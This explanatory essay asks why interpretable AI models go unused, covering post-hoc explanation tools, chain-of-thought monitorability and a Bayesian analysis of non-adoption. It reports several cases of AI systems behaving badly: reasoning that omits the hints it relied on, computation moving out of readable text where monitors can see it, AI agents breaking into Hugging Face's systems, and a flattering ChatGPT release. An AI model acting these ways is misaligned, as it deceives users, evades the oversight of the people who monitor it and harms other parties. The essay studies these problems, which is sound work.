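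The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and properly use its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and override it. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

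None of this requires a model that is interpretable by design. The Act mentions available interpretation tools as something that can help people oversee a system, so post-hoc explanations will probably satisfy it if they are reliable enough. No court has yet decided how reliable they must be. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so companies have had less reason to prepare.

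### Explanations as a cheaper substitute

SHAP, a widely used post-hoc tool, divides a prediction among the inputs. It works roughly like this for a loan applicant with missed payments and high debt:

1. Find the model's average prediction, say a 10% risk of default.
2. Estimate what the model would predict if it knew only about the missed payments (20%), only about the debt (15%), and about both (35%).
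3. Average each factor's effect over the two orders in which the model could learn about them. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so they get 15. Debt adds 5 or 15, so it gets 10.

The two contributions add up to the 25-point difference between this applicant and the average. A company can calculate them for a finished model, without retraining it or losing any accuracy. But step 2 involves guessing what the model would do with missing information, and different guesses give different explanations. Rudin calls SHAP and LIME, a similar tool, ineffective and untrustworthy.

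An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions well and still give the wrong reason. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may depend on these factors in a way the simple model couldn't capture. A similar mistake in a refusal letter would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

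Similar problems affect tools for large networks. Adebayo's essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random numbers. The classifier no longer worked, but fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still produced plausible maps. Adebayo also cites Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features that people can try to name. Partly random versions did as well as fully trained ones on three common tests, including how interpretable the features seemed and whether editing them changed the model's output as expected. Training the same autoencoder twice could also give different features.

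Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise these failures. The failures show that a plausible label is poor evidence that a post-hoc tool has found something the model uses, though they don't show that every post-hoc result is wrong.

Post-hoc interpretability tools can reduce demand for interpretable models even when the tools are unreliable. Suppose a standard training run costs $100 million and an interpretable model needs 1.5 times the compute. The interpretable model adds $50 million, while a team using post-hoc tools might cost $5 million. The interpretable model then has to provide at least $45 million more in benefits than the tools do. Buyers may also struggle to tell good explanations from bad ones, which makes it hard for a company like Guide Labs to charge more for better ones.

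### Selling understanding

But developers also have an incentive to make models interpretable, because they want to fix their products. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, even though some of its testers had felt that something was off. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the head of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that better debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that vague impression to a specific change in the model, much as programmers use debugging tools to find the faulty line in a program.

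Some evidence suggests that such tools can help. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, describes work with Goodfire on its Olmo models. The researchers looked for changes in behaviour that the training data was likely to cause. They found that one stage of training had made Olmo more willing to write a peculiar kind of story, a change nobody had thought to test for, and could then trace it to individual training examples.

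Goodfire wants to use the same understanding to control training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang. An ordinary update makes the model better at mathematics and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates the update into these two parts so that a developer can keep only the first. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model still learns the slang in another way. The company is therefore developing methods that avoid opposing gradient descent directly. It rejects building human ideas into the network by hand.

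Guide Labs does build them in. Adebayo reports that suppressing certain concepts in Steerling-8B cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than training on 10,000 labelled examples did. That could save a customer a lot of work, though 29% is still far too high for most products, and these are the company's own figures. The customer also has to accept a model that scores well below the best of its size.

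Investors evidently think that understanding models is worth paying for. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic had joined an earlier funding round, and in Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, Amodei describes interpretability as critical for developing powerful AI responsibly. This is evidence that developers want to understand their models. But Goodfire's customers can keep their standard networks, so its success could make an interpretable architecture less necessary.

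### Will laboratories give up performance for readable reasoning?

Chain-of-thought reasoning is a more direct test of what laboratories will give up. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models, which limits how many steps it can take before producing a token. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write intermediate steps as text and read them back, so they can use their layers many times on a long problem. People and monitoring software can also read this text.

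Developers adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because it made models better at difficult problems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that the benefit for safety was a coincidence. The popularity of chain-of-thought therefore doesn't show that laboratories would keep using a readable method if a less readable one performed better.

One such method feeds the model's internal numbers back into an earlier layer without turning them into words. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. The model would probably use only a fraction of that, but it could avoid reducing a complicated intermediate result to a single word. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried a version called Coconut on a small model. It was less accurate than written reasoning on school mathematics (34% against 43%) but more accurate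 on a planning task (97% against 78%). It needed fewer steps on both, but no one can read those steps directly.

In July 2025, 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere published an appeal to study and preserve readable reasoning. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were the lead authors. The researchers warned that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist", as quoted in Today Headline's *Researchers from top AI labs warn they may be losing the ability*. They also acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

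By autumn 2026, OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models could think for longer before writing each token of their reasoning. The models still write out their reasoning, but more of the computation can happen between tokens, where it isn't visible in the text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says that this change seems to make the models more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent.

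Developers may have to pay more for readable reasoning even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by Inc. Russia, found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down detailed steps. OpenAI attributed this to growing ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save compute. Its earlier work had found that a smaller model with long written reasoning could sometimes match a stronger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more compute, which gets expensive over millions of requests.

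Three OpenAI employees, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had warned the company about designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI fired all three around the start of October. Korbak says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he believes his warnings were the reason. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The company's research leaders agreed with the three that keeping models monitorable "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI", as Hindustan Times reports.

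A laboratory might want all laboratories to commit to readable reasoning at the same time. Suppose two laboratories each get a benefit of 3 if both keep readable reasoning and 1 if both abandon it. If only one abandons it, that laboratory gets 4 by taking customers from the other, which gets 0. Each does better by abandoning it whatever the other does, so both abandon it and get 1 instead of 3. A laboratory's choice then shows little about how much it values readable reasoning.

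In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed changing these incentives by having developers agree on limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a suitable milestone, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", which are tools that read a model's chain of thought. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a recent model has reached 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

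Under such an agreement, a laboratory would have to improve its understanding of its models before releasing its next improvement in performance. That would create much stronger commercial demand for readable models than exists today. But no other developer is reported to have agreed, and different laboratories' losses are hard to compare because the laboratories use different test data. Pachocki also expects present methods of checking models to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

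### Spending after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While OpenAI's staff investigated why this and other breaches had happened, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its value in February. The two companies didn't agree on a sale.

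On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. California had already sued the company, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents had shown a loss of control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems. The other three will look for misbehaviour and check whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests would catch it.

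These projects are fairly small. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes them but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other researchers said the assessors would have much less access than Altman promised in September. They can't read the company's internal messages, for example, and only some can talk to employees.

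The incidents therefore seem to have made OpenAI willing to pay more to understand its models. None of the four agreements involves building a model that is interpretable by design. This is unsurprising for a company that needs to know quickly why its expensive standard network misbehaved, since a new architecture would take years to develop and couldn't explain the old one. Laboratories don't publish their budgets for architecture research, so one could be working on an interpretable design without having announced it.

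## How strong is the evidence from non-adoption?

Non-adoption is fairly weak evidence that no interpretable language model could match standard ones. On plausible assumptions, it lowers the probability that a matching model is possible from 50% to between 35% and 48%. It would be strong evidence only if somebody would almost certainly have found such a model and laboratories would almost certainly have adopted it.

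### The calculation

Suppose a matching interpretable architecture exists. Let f be the probability that somebody has found it, meaning that they have built it and tested it well enough to know that it matches. Let a be the probability that it would now be in wide use if somebody had found it. The probability of wide use is then fa, and the probability of non-adoption is 1 − fa. If no such architecture exists, non-adoption is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

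P(exists, given non-adoption) = p(1 − fa) / (p(1 − fa) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability before taking non-adoption into account. If p is 50%, the results are:

| f | a | Probability that a match exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 46% |

The formula multiplies f by a, so a low value of either weakens the evidence. If a is 0.5, the probability can't fall below 33%, even if somebody has certainly found the architecture. If f and a are equal, both would have to be above 0.97 to bring the probability down to 5%.

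Evidence about f comes from how many designs researchers have tried, how large the models were and how well they tuned them. Steerling, for instance, used about a five-hundredth of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Evidence about a comes from what laboratories do with good designs and what they gain from reading their models. They adopted SwiGLU for a 0.5% lower loss than bilinear layers, so a is probably high for a readable design that performs better than standard ones, and probably much lower for one that only matches them.

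The two probabilities are also linked, because laboratories that value understanding would both search harder for a readable model and adopt one more quickly. Suppose laboratories are equally likely to value understanding or not, and that f and a are both 0.9 if they do and both 0.1 if they don't. Non-adoption then raises the probability that no match exists from 50% to 63%, but it raises the probability that laboratories don't value understanding by almost as much. For someone who started out 80% confident that a match exists, the probability that no match exists would rise only from 20% to 30%, but the probability that laboratories don't value understanding would rise from 50% to 74%.

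Steerling's scores are lower than those of other 8B models, which may be why nobody has adopted it. Someone who has already lowered p because of the scores should not lower it again by the full amount for non-adoption, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### When not finding something is evidence

Logic textbooks usually treat "nobody has shown that it exists, so it doesn't" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The philosopher Douglas Walton thinks some such arguments are reasonable. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) explains his view that they need a further premise, that somebody would have found evidence for the claim if it were true. Scientists who have tested the fungicide quintozene and found no harm to people can supply that premise, but someone who has run no tests can't. For interpretable networks, the premise would be that laboratories would be using one that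 matched standard networks if it existed, meaning that fa is close to 1.

Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, says that a lack of evidence for a claim justifies rejecting it only if the body of knowledge is complete and somebody has searched it extensively. A traveller who doesn't see Newry in the Belfast to Dublin timetable can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Nobody has a list of every possible architecture, so the argument from non-adoption fails the first condition.

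The rarer the interpretable designs that match standard networks, the more likely a partial search is to miss them. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes about twenty interpretable designs for language models. If one plausible design in 20 matched standard networks, researchers picking twenty at random would have a 64% chance of including at least one match. If only one in 200 matched, the chance would be 10%. Researchers pick designs that look promising, which raises these chances, but they have tested most of these designs only in small models, where a match is hard to recognise.

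Finding nothing in one place may also be weak evidence about another. In *Public health reasoning*, Cummings (2013) describes a 15-year French study and a review of the world literature that found no evidence that people could catch scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. She considers this a sound argument from ignorance. British scientists then relied heavily on the comparison with scrapie when they assessed BSE, a similar disease in cattle, and in 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught BSE. Likewise, the inefficiency of weight-sparse transformers is only weak evidence about concept layers.

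Cook (2011) contrasts the dodo with the coelacanth. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, and people rightly conclude that it is extinct. It was a large bird on one inhabited island, so f was close to 1. Scientists also thought the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. Coelacanths live in deep water, where hardly anyone was looking.

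In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that geologists who study the distant past argue from the absence of evidence even when they would not expect any to survive. He thinks they are justified because the argument gives them a framework for investigating its other assumptions. The argument from non-adoption is similarly useful even if its conclusion is doubtful, because researchers can check whether laboratories have looked for a readable model and find out what would persuade them to use one.

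### Failing to find alternatives

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) apply probability theory to a similar argument about scientific theories. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, failing to find an alternative to a theory makes it more likely that the theory fits all past and future observations. The proof works for anyone who isn't certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. But the failure also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

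One of their examples is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain why some elementary particles have mass. From the 1980s, physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data, though they had little confidence in any specific version. In 2012 experimenters found the particle that the mechanism predicts. The lack of alternatives had been good evidence for the general mechanism, but it hadn't settled the details. Similarly, a long failure to find other routes to intelligence might support 1a3orn's claim that intelligence needs many simple connected units, but it wouldn't show that every arrangement of those units is unreadable to people.

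The argument's force depends on the probabilities one starts with. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the values needed for a strong argument are plausible in a successful research field. This makes sense, because a field that has often found what it looked for probably has a high f. Research on interpretable language models doesn't yet have such a record.

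### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time already supported fairly well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and expects it to affect today's best theories too. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, describe these alternatives as theories that scientists will accept later, so nobody can count today's unconceived alternatives yet.

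Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected than earlier ones, and so may search more thoroughly. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, thinks the search has become less thorough, because professional scientists need their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants, whereas gentlemen with private incomes could pursue any idea they liked. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. He also cites models by Kevin Zollman in which better-connected researchers agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a worse theory.

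Zollman's result may apply to AI, where researchers share papers and code within days and most of them work on transformers. Dependence on grants is less of a problem, since a wealthy laboratory can pay for unusual research itself. People have also already thought of many interpretable designs, but some, such as concept layers and sparse weights, haven't been tested much at large scale.

Stanford's history is a reason to expect f to be low, and perhaps to expect that there are undiscovered architectures as capable as the transformer. But it gives no particular reason to expect those architectures to be interpretable. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's even though it is considerably harder to understand.

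### The comparison with markets

An economist might compare an interpretable network that appears to match standard ones to a $20 bill on the floor of a busy station. If the bill has been there for a week, it is probably fake, because otherwise somebody would have picked it up. A Slate Star Codex review of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book about such arguments describes the market economy as very good at exploiting opportunities to make money, so the comparison works best for an interpretable architecture that would also save money.

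In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy, which people tend to confuse. A market is efficient if its prices are neither too high nor too low, given anything one could know. He thinks this is true of Microsoft's shares. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mistakes. For example, houses can be overpriced for years because people who realise this can't bet against them. A system is adequate if it leaves no obvious, cheap way of doing good unused, such as a well-known method of saving ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

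Someone who knew that an interpretable design matched the transformer could not profit just by betting on it, as an investor can with an underpriced share. They would have to train a large model to prove it, find customers who would pay more for interpretability, and stop competitors from copying the design. Such a design could therefore remain unused even if several people knew it was as good.

Yudkowsky's book also describes conditions under which an inadequate system can last. The people who decide may not be the ones who benefit, as when a company chooses a risk score and a prisoner suffers from its mistakes. Decision-makers may be unable to get reliable information, as when buyers can't tell good explanations from bad ones. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone, which is the danger with readable reasoning. Each of these conditions lowers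 a, and the lack of reliable information probably also lowers f, because funders can't tell which research is promising.

Non-adoption tests two claims together, that a matching interpretable architecture exists and that the industry would find and use it. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out a similar problem in testing whether a market is efficient, which requires also assuming what prices it should produce. O'Reilly's *Efficiency versus Equilibrium* makes the point more generally: one has to specify what a market is supposed to do before testing whether it does. If the AI industry is only supposed to produce the most capable model for the money, leaving an equally capable interpretable one unused isn't a failure.

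### Deep networks before 2012, and a missing planet

In 2011 few people used deep neural networks. Some banks had used neural networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s, but most computer vision methods relied on features that engineers designed by hand. Someone who started from even odds and set f and a at 0.9 would have given deep networks a 16% chance of matching those methods. The next year, AlexNet, a deep network, won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

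The mistake would have been setting f too high, because researchers could hardly have shown how well deep networks worked until they had graphics chips and large collections of labelled pictures. The value of a was about right, because most of the field switched within a few years of seeing the result. With f at 0.2, the estimate would have been 45%.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* relies on a history that gives a reason to doubt its argument from non-adoption. Just before connectionism overtook the older methods, the same argument would have wrongly counted against connectionism.

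But deep networks are a famous example of a neglected idea because they later succeeded. Most unused ideas stay unused because they don't work well. For example, most of the 40-odd transformer variants that Narang and colleagues tested did no better than the original. Deep networks show that judging an idea by its non-adoption can be badly wrong, but we can't tell from this one case how often that happens.

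The failed search for the planet Vulcan was informative. Mercury's orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers had good reason to take him seriously, because observers had found Neptune in 1846 close to where he had predicted it from similar irregularities in Uranus's orbit. They looked for Vulcan for decades and found nothing. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) uses the case to show that absence of evidence can be a good reason to conclude that something doesn't exist.

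In the search for Vulcan, f was high. Astronomers knew roughly where the planet had to be, their telescopes could probably have detected one large enough to disturb Mercury, and whoever found it would have become famous. The search for a readable language model lacks the first two advantages, because researchers don't know which kind of design to look for and often can't recognise a match without training large models in pairs.

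The failure to find Vulcan was good evidence that the planet did not exist, but it would have been wrong to conclude that neither Newton's theory nor any other could explain Mercury's orbit. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a theory that nobody had thought of when the search began.

The Cyc project is a more recent case within AI. Its team had strong reasons to want it to work and tried for decades, so its failure is much better evidence against handwritten knowledge as a route to general intelligence than the absence of a readable transformer is against readable transformers.

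### Different answers for different models

For tables and images, researchers can often compare the models directly instead of inferring performance from adoption. An additive model matches boosted trees and deep networks on TabArena's credit data but is clearly worse on the chemical data, and neither result depends on which models people use. Where an interpretable model does match, its lack of use shows that people can leave a model unused even when it performs as well as the alternatives, which could happen with language models too.

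For language models, the strength of the evidence from non-adoption depends on what people want to read from the model. The values of f and a below are rough judgements, and each row starts from even odds to isolate the effect of non-adoption.

| Language model | f | a | Probability after non-adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable final step, better or cheaper than a standard model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 35% |
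| Readable final step, only equal to a standard model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 46% |
| Readable circuits throughout, equal to a standard model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 48% |

A model with readable circuits has a higher a than one with only a readable final step, because it would be far more useful for finding dangerous behaviour. Its f is very low, because few groups have looked and the search may be extremely hard. OpenAI's estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute is a good reason to start well below even odds that such a model exists, so the 48% shouldn't be read as its chance of existing. Non-adoption adds almost no further evidence against it. Non-adoption also adds no evidence against a language model that a person could work through from start to finish, because size already rules that out.

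Even good designs take time to spread, and mixtures of experts took about seven years. OpenAI published its weight-sparse transformers in 2025, and Steerling came out in 2026. Even if one of these designs could match standard models, laboratories probably wouldn't have adopted it yet, so non-adoption is very weak evidence so far that the designs fall short. It would be much stronger evidence if laboratories tested concept layers thoroughly at large scale and still weren't using them in 2035.

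### How the argument can weaken its own evidence

People who believe that no interpretable architecture can match standard networks have less reason to look for one. If funders and researchers act on this belief, f stops rising, but the years without a discovery keep adding up and can look like growing evidence that no such architecture exists.

Suppose that, if a match exists, researchers have a 10% chance of finding it in any year. After ten years, f is 65%. With a at 0.9, non-adoption lowers the probability of a match from 50% to 29%. After ten more years of the same effort, f would be 88% and the probability 17%. But suppose most researchers accept the argument and stop after the first decade, and the yearly chance falls to 1%. By the end of the second decade, f has risen only to 68%, and the probability should be 28%. An estimate that assumed constant effort over the twenty years would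 wrongly put it at 17%.

Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses a similar worry about science. Some philosophers think important parts of our best theories are at least approximately true, so radically different theories probably aren't. Stanford argued that these philosophers have little or no reason to encourage scientists to develop such alternatives. One answer is that failing to find a better theory justifies confidence only if the search was good, so people who want to stay confident have a reason to keep looking.

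Deciding what to do is also separate from deciding what to believe. Walton's examples of arguing from ignorance include a person who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded and treats it as if it were. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that the person has inferred only that the gun might be loaded, which is enough to justify being careful. A government could similarly plan for the possibility that no readable language model arrives, while funding research to find one.

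Research into interpretable architectures that match standard ones can be worthwhile even if such an architecture is fairly unlikely to exist. Suppose a $50 million project has a 10% chance of finding one if it exists. If the probability that one exists is 46%, the project breaks even when a match is worth about $1.1 billion. At 16%, the match has to be worth about $3.1 billion.
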